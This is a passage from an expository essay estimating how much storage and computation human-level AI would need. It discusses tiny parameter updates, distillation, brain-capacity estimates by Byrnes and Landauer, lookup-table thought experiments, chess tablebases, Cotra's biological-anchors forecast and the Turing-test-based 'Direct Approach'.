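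Repetition also helped much less here than it did with Sudoku, raising the network's score from 38 per cent after the first step to about 40 per cent after the rest. Voting over 1,000 versions of each puzzle mattered more, since a single attempt solved only 29 per cent. The ability on ARC-AGI therefore comes from the network and its labels together, along with a good deal of computation, and 7 million parameters understates the system's size.

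### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller number in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze all 7.6 billion parameters of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained 13 new ones, which take up 26 bytes. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76 to 91 per cent.

Their method is an extreme version of the LoRA adapter. For each frozen matrix W, it calculates

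W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V describe the strongest patterns already present in W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers v, and many layers share the same ones. They work like a few dials that strengthen or weaken combinations of patterns the model already has.

Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each hold at most 208 bits (26 bytes), about as much information as four or five of the invented biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li used. That is far too little to encode English, arithmetic and the ability to read a word problem. The 26 bytes describe only the difference between the original model and the improved one, so using them also requires the original model's 15 gigabytes.

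Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and had to change only its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Several of their other results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95 per cent of their best performance. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, and the researchers note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems.

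The starting score also depends on how one runs the test. Another table in the same paper takes its baseline from earlier work. There, the model scores 88 per cent on GSM8K before the extra training, and training 13 parameters raises that only to 92. So much of the jump from 76 to 91 may come from getting the model to present its answers properly.

The gains on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, the average score rose from 40 per cent to 50 with 13 trained parameters, to 53 with 196, and to 55 with all 7.6 billion. Thirteen parameters therefore gave about two-thirds of the benefit of full training. But a model with 3 billion parameters averaged only 48 even after full training. A tiny adjustment can bring out most of a model's mathematical ability, but the extent of that ability still depends on the large frozen part.

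### The information in a reward

Such small updates worked only when the model learned from rewards. Training 13 parameters to imitate written solutions raised the GSM8K score to only 83 per cent, and imitation generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as learning from rewards.

Turing's remark about a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments helps to explain why. If a teacher marks each answer right or wrong, a mark conveys at most one bit on average, and the entropy formula shows that this maximum occurs when the pupil succeeds half the time. The average is 0.8 bits at a success rate of 76 per cent, 0.08 bits at 1 per cent, and about 0.00002 bits at one in a million, where nearly every mark is "wrong".

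In the GSM8K experiment, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and went through the set three times. Those 90,000 attempts supplied at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. A billion attempts would supply at most 125 megabytes.

A written solution contains much more. At just one bit per token, 200 tokens of working contain 200 bits, but many of them record the writer's choice of words. A model trained to imitate the solution has to learn the wording along with the method, because nothing in the text separates them. Rewards do separate them, because over many attempts only the useful features of an answer correlate with success. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this is why reward training needs so little capacity.

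Training by reward therefore works well for selecting among things a model can already do, but poorly for teaching it arbitrary facts, such as the secret codes that Tan and colleagues' adapter failed to learn.

This limit applies only to information that comes from the marks. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, each with three possible results, so the results supplied at most about 9 megabytes. But the program's search also gave the network a detailed target for every move.

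### Small language models

Small open language models are a better test of Karpathy's idea of a cognitive core than puzzle networks or 13-parameter updates, because the whole model is small and can do many things. Their rising scores on GPQA Diamond suggest that they have improved quickly at answering difficult questions, while their recall of rare facts has stayed the same, as the idea predicts.

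*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small model can solve competition mathematics problems. The researchers used rewards to train an adapter for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the two together take up about 3 gigabytes. The best version cost about nine dollars to train and solved 43 per cent of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students.

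The nine dollars paid only for the last step of training. The starting model had already been trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Developers call this distillation, and it gives a small model far more information than rewards do, because every token of a solution is an example of what to write next. The finished model stores the ability in its own weights and runs without DeepSeek-R1. But the result doesn't show whether it could have been trained to the same level without first building a large model.

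### Facts in a separate memory

Some designs separate factual storage from reasoning inside a single large model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps 196 billion of its 748 billion parameters in Engram, a lookup table indexed by the last few tokens of the text. After the words "Alexander the", for instance, the model can fetch information about the phrase directly instead of using several layers to work out which Alexander is meant.

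Such a table can help with reasoning as well as factual questions. In early 2026, DeepSeek compared a model that had an Engram memory with one of the same total size and computation that did not. The memory improved scores on factual tests, and improved scores on some reasoning tests even more. DeepSeek's explanation is that the lookups take over routine recall from the early layers, which leaves more of the network free for other work. If so, storing facts and reasoning compete for the same layers, and separating them can help.

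But moving information into a table does not reduce the space it needs. At 2 bits per parameter, 196 billion parameters can hold about 49 gigabytes. The main network in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has 552 billion parameters, hundreds of times more than Karpathy's guess for a core. Those parameters hold many facts as well as skills, so we can't tell from the design how small the reasoning part could be. A direct test would be to keep the memory large, shrink the main network step by step, and record when the model can no longer solve unfamiliar problems.

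## Does a small store of knowledge mean that a small machine is enough?

In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a machine as good at science as John von Neumann could probably run on one gaming computer. Byrnes gave this a 75 per cent chance for a PC of that year with an RTX 4090 graphics card, assuming people had already known for three years how to build such a machine. The argument depends on an estimate of how much an adult brain stores, and much of the criticism is about whether a machine needs room for much more than that.

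### Ten gigabytes on a gaming computer

Byrnes started from GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters take up 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and guessed that compression could cut this to 100 gigabytes with little harm. He also guessed that GPT-3 knew 100 times as much as any one person about the things language models know, such as vocabulary, insects and celebrity gossip. One person's knowledge of this kind would then take up 1 gigabyte, or about 10¹⁰ bits. From brain scans and the effects of injuries, Byrnes judged that about a tenth of the cortex mainly stores such knowledge. If the rest is equally dense, the whole cortex holds

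10 × 10¹⁰ = 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes.

Spread over 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 0.001 bits per synapse. Byrnes says this figure is low partly because synapses do calculations as well as storing information. A single fact used in 1,000 different calculations might need 1,000 synapses.

As a check, someone who stored 100 bits a second, day and night, for 25 years would also end up with about 10 gigabytes. Byrnes thought this rate, which is fifty times Landauer's, was if anything too high.

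The inputs are rough. At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could hold only 44 to 79 gigabytes, and nobody has measured how much more it knew than a person. The weakest step is extrapolating from a tenth of the cortex to all of it, because much of the rest deals with sight, sound and movement. Byrnes replies that existing models for speech recognition, image labelling and robot control probably each compress to less than a gigabyte. But the robots of 2023 were far clumsier than people, so the size of their software does not show how much a person's motor skills require. Even so, 10 gigabytes is eighty times Landauer's estimate, which leaves plenty of room for skills that Landauer did not test.

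The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory and can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read a 10-gigabyte store 100 times a second. It also performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. Byrnes put the brain's requirement at 10¹⁴ operations a second, allowing one for each signal that crosses a synapse, and expected a good program to need far fewer because it would not have to imitate nerve cells. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, shows how much computation exact imitation can add. It ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly on a 3,000-megahertz PC, but rougher imitations had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

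### Yudkowsky's home computer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made a much stronger claim. He would not be surprised if human engineers eventually got general intelligence to run on a home computer from 1995, though coming close might take them a hundred or a thousand years. He thought a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, an Intel processor from 1982.

Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim and doubted the one about the 286. That chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspected was too little for the knowledge a person uses. It is also probably too slow to make up for the shortage by working things out again each time. Sixteen megabytes is 128 million bits, about an eighth of what Landauer thought an adult remembers.

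Vision would be difficult too. A 12.5-megahertz 286 processing small grey images of 320 by 240 pixels, thirty times a second, would have about five clock cycles per pixel, and one multiplication takes at least 13. A clever program could sample one pixel in sixteen and then track only the part of the image that mattered, so slow hardware does not rule out some useful vision. The memory limit is harder to get around. A home computer of 1995 also typically had 8 or 16 megabytes of memory, but its hard disk held several hundred. Landauer's 125 megabytes would have fitted on the disk, although reading them all would have taken most of a minute.

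### Kim Peek's nine thousand books

In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit from 10 to 100 gigabytes after a commenter pointed to Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word, including telephone directories. At a million characters per book and one bit per character, the books contain 9 × 10⁹ bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. Byrnes assumed a simpler code that stores a number for each word, which gives about 3 gigabytes. He did not know how much more Peek could have memorised, for instance whether he could have learned books of random letters.

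The number of books is hard to verify, since nobody could have tested Peek on all of them. But even a tenth of them would contain nearly as much as Landauer's estimate for everything an adult remembers. If the full number is right, Peek stored about 9 bits for every waking second over fifty years. His brain was anatomically unusual, so other people may not be able to do the same, but his case suggests that Landauer's figure is not a limit on what a brain can hold.

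The same commenter noted that, until late in life, Peek made few connections between the things he had read. Several extra gigabytes of text did not give him a correspondingly better understanding of the world.

Byrnes said he had left enough margin that the change would not affect his conclusion. However, 100 gigabytes would not fit on the graphics card, so the computer would have to keep most of it in main memory. The link to the card carries only about 30 gigabytes a second, so reading the whole store would take more than three seconds instead of a hundredth of a second.

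The conclusion could still hold if the machine rarely needed the whole store. Byrnes gives the example of a man who looks at a painting and notices nothing until a friend mentions a silly drawing from their schooldays. He then sees the resemblance immediately. If his brain had checked the painting against every memory, he would not have needed the hint. Some large language models are already similarly selective. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, uses about 2 per cent of its parameters for each token it writes.

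### Spare room for learning

Byrnes also corrected himself for confusing learned information with storage capacity. He had come to think that a learner needs much more storage than its finished knowledge takes up.

A belief that takes only a few bits to store can take many more to learn, because the learner may need to keep track of several explanations at once. Suppose a shop is shut on two rainy Tuesdays. It may close every Tuesday, or whenever it rains, or the owner may have been ill. Someone who keeps a rough tally for each explanation can settle the matter after a few more visits, while someone with room for only one belief has to discard the others and may need to see the evidence again. Byrnes suggests that the cortex tracks an enormous number of such possibilities, nearly all of them false. Landauer also thought that the brain had far more capacity than it filled, although he connected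 this with flexible recall.

Another commenter suggested that the brain holds 100 to 1,000 times less information than a language model but has far more connections than it needs to store that information, and that the extra connections let it learn from less data and tolerate unreliable cells. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives some idea of how much less data a larger model could need. It predicts that a model with 80 billion parameters trained on about 330 billion tokens would match one with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion, so a model ten times larger would need about 45 times less data.

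Even with unlimited parameters, the formula still requires about 90 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as a child has heard by the age of five. The formula may not hold for such extreme ratios or for a different learning method. But if it is even roughly right, spare capacity explains only part of why people learn from so little language.

### Shrinking a network after training

If much of a network's capacity is useful only for learning, engineers should be able to remove it after training, and they often can. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Song Han and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with 61 million parameters, deleted the weakest connections and retrained the rest. After several rounds, 6.7 million parameters remained and the network was as accurate as before.

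Distillation can also produce a smaller network, which can learn from the large network's probabilities as well as its final answers. The probabilities carry information that a label lacks, such as that a particular image of a 2 looks slightly like a 3 but not at all like a 4. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a large network that made 67 errors on 10,000 handwritten digits. A network about half the size made 146 errors when trained on the labels alone, but only 74 when it also learned from the large network. The smaller network was therefore large enough to hold the better solution, even though training on the labels alone had not found it.

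*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), by Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, offers one explanation. They pruned trained networks to less than a fifth of their size, reset the remaining connections to their original random starting values, and trained them again. These small networks learned as well as the full ones had, but did worse when given new random starting values. A large network may therefore succeed partly because it contains many possible small networks, a few of which happen to have good starting values.

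Language models seem to have less spare capacity. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed about half the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model with little loss of accuracy. That model had seen only about one token per parameter, and there is evidence that longer training uses up spare capacity. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights does more damage when the model has trained on more tokens.

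These results suggest that a finished system can be smaller than the learner that produced it, typically by a factor of two to ten. That is far less than the 5,000-fold difference between Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes and the 51 terabytes that a low estimate of the synapse count implies.

### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, accepts that the brain probably holds much less information than its synapse count suggests. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, he argues that this has little to do with the size of an efficient machine, because compact storage requires more computation. For example, a network that stores a three-dimensional scene must use all of its parameters to compute the colour and solidity of a single point. A tree or a lookup structure takes more space but can find the same point in a few steps.

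The original networks of this kind, called neural radiance fields, take up about 5 megabytes per scene. In *PlenOctrees for Real-time Rendering of Neural Radiance Fields* (2021), Alex Yu and colleagues converted them into trees of about 2 gigabytes, about 400 times as large, which rendered images more than 3,000 times as fast.

Cannell thinks the same trade-off applies to the brain, which has many connections that are mostly idle, while a language model has fewer and uses them all the time. He estimates a machine with 10¹⁴ connections would need about 100 RTX 4090 cards to run at the brain's speed, because a single card cannot fetch the weights from memory fast enough.

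Byrnes replied that if the brain used extra storage to save computation, it should need much less computation than GPT-3 for similar work. He estimated that a tenth of the cortex performs 3 × 10¹² operations in the 0.3 seconds a thought takes, and that GPT-3 needs a tenth as many, 3 × 10¹¹, to process one token and learn from it. The usual rule of six operations per parameter gives about 10¹² for GPT-3, which reduces its advantage to a factor of three. Cannell's figures for the two are roughly equal.

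The reply weakens the objection but does not refute it. The comparison shows no sign that the brain uses much less computation, but it equates one GPT-3 token with one human thought, which is generous to GPT-3. Cannell also points out that the brain learned language from perhaps a hundredth of the data, so its extra connections may reduce the experience it needs instead of the computation.

But Cannell's claim that efficient circuits are never compact is too strong. Weight sharing in image networks removes most of the stored weights without adding any multiplications. The extra computation that a smaller store requires depends on what the designer removes.

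### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the most extreme way to replace computation with storage, a machine that passes an hour-long imitation game by looking up its replies. Programmers write down a sensible answer to everything the judge could type first, then to everything the judge could type next, and so on. Block concluded that such a machine would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the table.

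The size of the table is easy to estimate. Suppose that in five minutes of typed conversation the judge and the machine each type 100 words. Only the judge's words add entries, because, as McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out, they determine all the machine's replies. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber allows 5 bits of information per word of English. The judge's 100 words then contain 500 bits, and the table needs about

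2⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ entries.

The count above covers only fairly ordinary English, and a judge trying to expose the machine could type something stranger. McDermott allowed for names, odd punctuation and up to 500 characters a turn, and estimated about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs at each turn. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Over the fifty turns of an hour's conversation, the number of possible input sequences has more than 18,000 digits (McDermott gives 17,500, a multiplication error).

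Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a lookup table the size of the universe could support. He assumed spoken English at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second, and a storage density of one bit in the smallest volume that has any meaning in physics. The table could support 37 seconds of conversation, or 27 if signals also had to cross the store in time to deliver the reply. A universe ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds, because each extra second of conversation multiplies the number of entries by about 100,000. At a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a store a mile in radius could support less than six seconds.

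Block accepted that the machine might be physically impossible. His argument was about what the word "intelligent" means, and it required only that the machine be conceivable. For an engineer, the size of the table shows why conversation requires computation. In McDermott's example, the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name. A table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give, while a program needs one instruction to save the name and another to retrieve it.

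Programs of known size can now hold such conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges exchange text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When prompted to play a particular character, Llama 3.1 405B convinced the judges that it was the human 56 per cent of the time. Its parameters take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and it needs roughly 10¹⁴ operations to write 100 words. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that fits in about 200 lines of code, convinced the judges 23 per cent of the time.

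The table need not contain much more information than the program. McDermott notes that nobody would have to write the entries by hand, because a computer could in principle run a conversational program on every possible input and record the results. Like AlphaZero's trained network, the table would then have a description only slightly longer than the program that produced it, but using the table would still require all 10¹⁵⁰ entries.

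### Chess endings

Chess players use real tables of this kind. To build one, a program works backwards from every checkmate and records whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss. The Syzygy tables cover every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

| Pieces on the board | Approximate size of the tables |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 GB |
| Up to 6 | 150 GB |
| Up to 7 | 18 TB |

The seven-piece tables cover about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions at a third of a bit each, which is possible because most results are easy to predict from similar positions. A complete game starts with 32 pieces and has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ possible positions. At the same rate, a table for all of them would take 2 × 10⁴³ bytes.

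The chess program Stockfish plays the whole game far better than any person, and a recent version takes up less than 100 megabytes. It searches through continuations and uses a small neural network to evaluate the resulting positions. It does not play perfectly. Some seven-piece positions take more than 500 accurate moves to win, much further than the program can search, whereas the table gives the right result at once. Stockfish can use the tables as it plays, but they improve its results only slightly, since most games are decided earlier.

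Chess programs also differ in how they balance knowledge and search. In its 2017 match against Stockfish, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. AlphaZero's network evaluated each position much better than Stockfish's handwritten rules, so AlphaZero didn't have to search most of the alternatives. But running the network took so much arithmetic that AlphaZero needed specialised processors to examine even 80,000 positions a second.

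### Memory for a running model

A language model's cache of intermediate results can be very large. Llama 3.1 8B keeps two lists of 1,024 numbers in each of its 32 layers for every token it has read or written. At 16 bits per number, that comes to

2 × 1,024 × 32 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes per token.

A text of 128,000 tokens, the longest the model accepts, therefore needs a cache of 17 gigabytes, slightly more than the model's parameters take up. An RTX 4090 cannot hold both. Every extra conversation needs its own cache, although all of them can share one copy of the parameters. Small models that reason by writing out long solutions also need large caches, since 100,000 tokens of working take up 13 gigabytes. With DeepSeek's newer design, the main part of the cache would take only 114 megabytes for 128,000 tokens.

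A machine's short-term memory might take more space than its long-term store. Byrnes expected it to be small by comparison, because the cortex has only about 20 billion neurons and a machine could keep a little information about each. But one byte per neuron is 20 gigabytes, twice his original estimate for everything the brain has learned. He may still be right if a machine can do the same work without tracking as many things as the cortex has neurons.

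A machine that keeps learning needs even more memory. Byrnes considers continual learning essential for a human-level system. Standard training methods use about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the parameter, 2 for the direction in which to change it, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 gigabytes during training, not counting any text. Freezing the model and training a 40-million-parameter adapter would add only about 0.6 gigabytes. But at 3 bits per parameter, the adapter could store just 15 megabytes of new information, about as much as a person would gain in three years at Landauer's rate.

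## How were size estimates turned into forecasts of human-level AI, and how have they held up?

Most forecasters have used size estimates only as a first step toward predicting when someone could afford to train a human-level system. The best-known calculation of this kind is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the draft report that contained the genome anchor. TAI, or transformative AI, means a model that would, with many copies running, change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and then when a developer could pay for them.

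### From the speed of a brain to a number of parameters

Cotra's central estimate was that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Cotra assumed that a human-level machine would need ten times as many, because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain's.

To turn speed into size, Cotra looked at how heavily a typical network uses its parameters. Networks perform roughly 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they run. Cotra thought that somewhere between one run every ten seconds and ten runs a second would let a machine keep pace with a person, since people speak about 2.5 words a second, read about 4, and take a quarter of a second to react. Each parameter would then take part in 0.1 to 1,000 operations a second, and a machine doing 10¹⁶ operations a second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra expected developers to favour designs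 that use each parameter heavily, and so divided by about 30:

10¹⁶ ÷ 30 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

This is close to the number of synapses in a brain, but the agreement is not independent evidence, because estimates of the brain's speed come largely from multiplying the number of synapses by how often they pass a signal.

### The length of a training example

The cost of training then follows from

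operations = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations per second of experience, P is the number of parameters, K × P^α is the number of training examples, and H is the length of each example in seconds. Cotra took K to be about 1,700 and α about 0.8, which gives 0.8 trillion examples for a network with 70 billion parameters. Two years later DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model of that size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, so this part of the forecast was good if each token counts as an example. For 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the same formula gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples, or about two per parameter.

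An error in the brain's estimated speed enters this formula twice, because a faster machine does more computation per example and also has more parameters, so it needs more examples. If the brain is ten times faster than Cotra thought, training takes 63 times as much computation.

H is Cotra's "effective horizon length", the amount of experience a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that answers customers' calls might need only seconds, because most replies can be judged on their own. But Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution developed that ability in animals by testing each change over a lifetime, so training for it might take months or years of experience per example.

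The horizon could be shorter if people reward promising steps without waiting for the final result, or if a model learns a method on short problems that also works on long ones, as with arithmetic. It could also be shorter if most of the training goes to short skills, with only a few long examples at the end. In one simple model of this mixture, Cotra gave a share q of the examples to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average example lasts 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges.

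| Anchor | What it assumes | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
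| Long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10 per cent went to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. That anchor is based on a population of 10²¹ animals at any one time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each animal about as complex as a tiny worm and doing 10⁴ operations a second. Neither the evolution anchor nor the lifetime anchor depends on an assumption about model size.

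Cotra combined these figures with forecasts of cheaper computing, better algorithms and larger budgets. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, the result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and about 78 per cent by 2100.

### Does a brain-sized model need brain-sized data?

At 32 seconds each, the middle of the short range, 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples add up to about 660 million years of experience, while a person reaches full ability in about 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) with a brain roughly the size of Cotra's model.

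The argument for this step is that adding parameters helps little without adding data. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with a trillion parameters and a trillion training tokens has a loss 0.117 nats per token above the entropy of the text. Multiplying the parameters by a thousand, with the same text, lowers this excess only to 0.088. A developer could get the same improvement for far less money by adding some text. So if a task requires 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, it must also require a matching amount of data, because otherwise a much smaller network could do it.

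This reasoning is sound if the task needs a brain-sized network, but Cotra's calculation assumes that it does. The calculation bases the number of parameters on the size of the brain, rather than on an analysis of the task, and uses the scaling law to find how much data such a network could put to good use. If brains have so many synapses for other reasons, such as unreliable cells, the lack of weight sharing or the need to learn from little experience, neither the large network nor the large dataset is necessary.

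There is also no natural unit for comparing training examples with parameters. An example could be a single token or a passage of a thousand tokens that the network processes together. The scaling law has the same shape either way, but the ratio of examples to parameters changes by a factor of a thousand. The choice of unit is even wider for a brain. Hinton, for example, compared the number of synapses with the number of seconds in a lifetime.

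Cotra explained the gap between people and networks by proposing that evolution had already done much of the training. This is plausible, but the amount of data needed then depends on how much of that training a developer has to repeat, which the scaling law cannot determine.

### Yudkowsky's criticism and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imagined dialogues with forecasters. The first is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also reasoned from the brain's computing power and projected in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Computers reached the speed he thought necessary, but human-level AI did not arrive then, because nobody yet knew what program to run.

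Yudkowsky argued that comparisons with biology are almost no guide to when AI will arrive, because the computation a task needs depends on the method, and engineers would not use the brain's method. Separately, he argued that Cotra's dates were too late, because he expected researchers to find a better method long before anyone could afford the brute-force one.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, argued that most of the criticism was directed at assumptions the report did not make. He saw the method as giving an upper bound on the arrival date, not a precise forecast. If training one enormous network with known methods would probably work, then transformative AI should arrive by about the time someone can afford to do that, and a better method would only make it arrive sooner. He granted that the report gave people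 who expected AI sooner for other reasons no argument for changing their minds.

Karnofsky's reading of the forecast as a bound is the better defence of the method, but it makes the forecast less informative. Many readers had treated the median of about 2050 as a best guess, whereas a bound can be correct and still be decades later than the actual date. The bound also fails if the brute-force method doesn't work at all, and Cotra gave that possibility some weight.

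*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), by Daniel Dewey, set an upper bound on size by estimating how large a network would have to be to match anything a brain can do in one second. If a second of brain activity takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations and a network uses 10 operations per parameter, the network needs 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. Dewey then made the generous assumption that evolution had trained the brain perfectly for the task. Under the 2020 scaling law, an efficiently trained network must be about twice as large as a fully trained one to reach the same loss, so the bound rises to between 2 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters. Dewey expected most tasks to need far fewer, noting that small networks could already recognise images and choose good moves in Go. Longer reasoning would come from repeating one-second steps, as the puzzle networks repeat the same few layers.

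### How long can a model fool a judge?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach, which starts from how closely a model's writing matches a person's and doesn't require any estimate of the brain. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) gives a clear derivation.

A judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. Suppose a person would use the next word with probability 0.02 and the model would use it with probability 0.01. Seeing that word doubles the odds that the writer is a person. Odds multiply, so their logarithms add, and after n tokens the evidence in favour of a person is

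ln(p₁/q₁) + ln(p₂/q₂) + … + ln(pₙ/qₙ),

where p is the person's probability for each token that appeared and q is the model's. The judge starts with even odds and stops when they reach ten to one either way, which means a total of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 or −2.3.

If a person wrote the text, the average contribution of a token is the KL divergence between the person's probabilities and the model's. This is also the model's loss L minus the entropy E of the person's writing, so the judge needs about

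n ≈ ln 10 / (L − E)

tokens. Halving the excess loss doubles the length of text for which the model can pass. Any one test can be shorter or longer, because the total wanders up and down as it drifts. When the model wrote the text, the evidence builds up at a slightly different rate, which Liu treats as equal for a model that is already close to human.

This judge knows both sets of probabilities exactly, and no real judge does. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore included a slowdown factor s, the number of times more text a real judge needs:

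n ≈ s × ln 10 / (L − E).

Liu estimated s from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. They guessed correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time after reading 30 to 50 tokens, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Liu calculated that an ideal judge of GPT-4 should get 0.14 nats per token, so s is between 5 and 14. The estimate is rough because the game used several models and Liu had to guess how much computation had gone into them. An internal poll at Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu worked, gave a median estimate for s of 53 and a range from about 10 to 290.

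### From a judge's patience to a parameter count

The Chinchilla formula converts the allowed excess loss into a size. With unlimited training text, only the term for the model's size remains. The original constants give

406.4 / N^0.34 = L − E, so N = (406.4 / (L − E))^(1/0.34).

An excess of 0.01 nats requires about 4 × 10¹³ parameters, and an excess of 0.001 requires about 3 × 10¹⁶. An ideal judge would need 230 tokens to detect the first model and 2,300 to detect the second. Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens the judge needs therefore requires a model nearly 900 times larger.

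Barnett and Besiroglu used writing a scientific paper as their test case. If a model can write whole papers that expert readers can't tell from human ones, it can presumably do much of a scientist's work. Liu assumes a paper is 4,000 words long, or about 4,800 tokens. The model size needed to pass this test depends enormously on the judge.

| Slowdown factor | Allowed excess loss, nats per token | Parameters needed with unlimited text |
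|---|---|---|
| 1 (ideal judge) | 0.0005 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 0.0048 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 14 | 0.0067 | 1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 53 | 0.0255 | 2 × 10¹² |

With a factor of 10, the estimate happens to equal Cotra's brain-based figure, but with a factor of 53 it falls to the size of existing models. Nobody has measured the factor for an expert reading a paper.

The fitted exponent matters nearly as much. If the formula is right about a model of Chinchilla's size but the true exponent is 0.30 instead of 0.34, the size needed for an excess of 0.001 nats becomes 2 × 10¹⁷ parameters. With an exponent of 0.40, it becomes 5 × 10¹⁵, about one-fortieth as many. The largest model in the experiments behind the formula had 16 billion parameters, so even an estimate of 4 × 10¹³ is an extrapolation by a factor of more than 2,000.

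The forecast is also uncertain because nobody can directly measure E, the entropy of human text. The judge's task depends on L − E, and a training run gives only the model's loss, L. The original and corrected Chinchilla fits differ by 0.13 nats per token on the value of E, which is thirteen times the 0.01 nats that the calculation has to resolve. Estimates from other methods differ even more. Liu converts the Chinchilla value to 0.54 bits per character, while text compression contests point to about 0.8. Different texts and tokenisers may explain part of the gap. But if the true entropy is higher than the fitted one, existing models are already closer to human text than the formula implies, and a smaller model would be enough.

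### Why the judge's test asks for too much

These sizes are best treated as upper limits, because a model can do useful work without passing for human. If it used "delve" ten times as often as people do, a judge would soon identify it, but its proofs could still be correct. To lower its loss, a model has to match human spelling mistakes, habits of phrasing and changes of subject as well as human reasoning, and the test does not separate reasoning from the rest. The calculation also assumes that developers train a model only to predict text. Any method that improves reasoning directly could give a smaller model the same ability.

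The limit also has a weakness, because passing the test guarantees competence only if the judge would notice incompetence. With a slowdown factor of 10, a model that barely passes the test over the length of a paper has left enough evidence for an ideal judge to reach odds of ten billion to one that a model wrote it. Some of that evidence might be a faulty step in an argument, which a hurried reviewer would miss.

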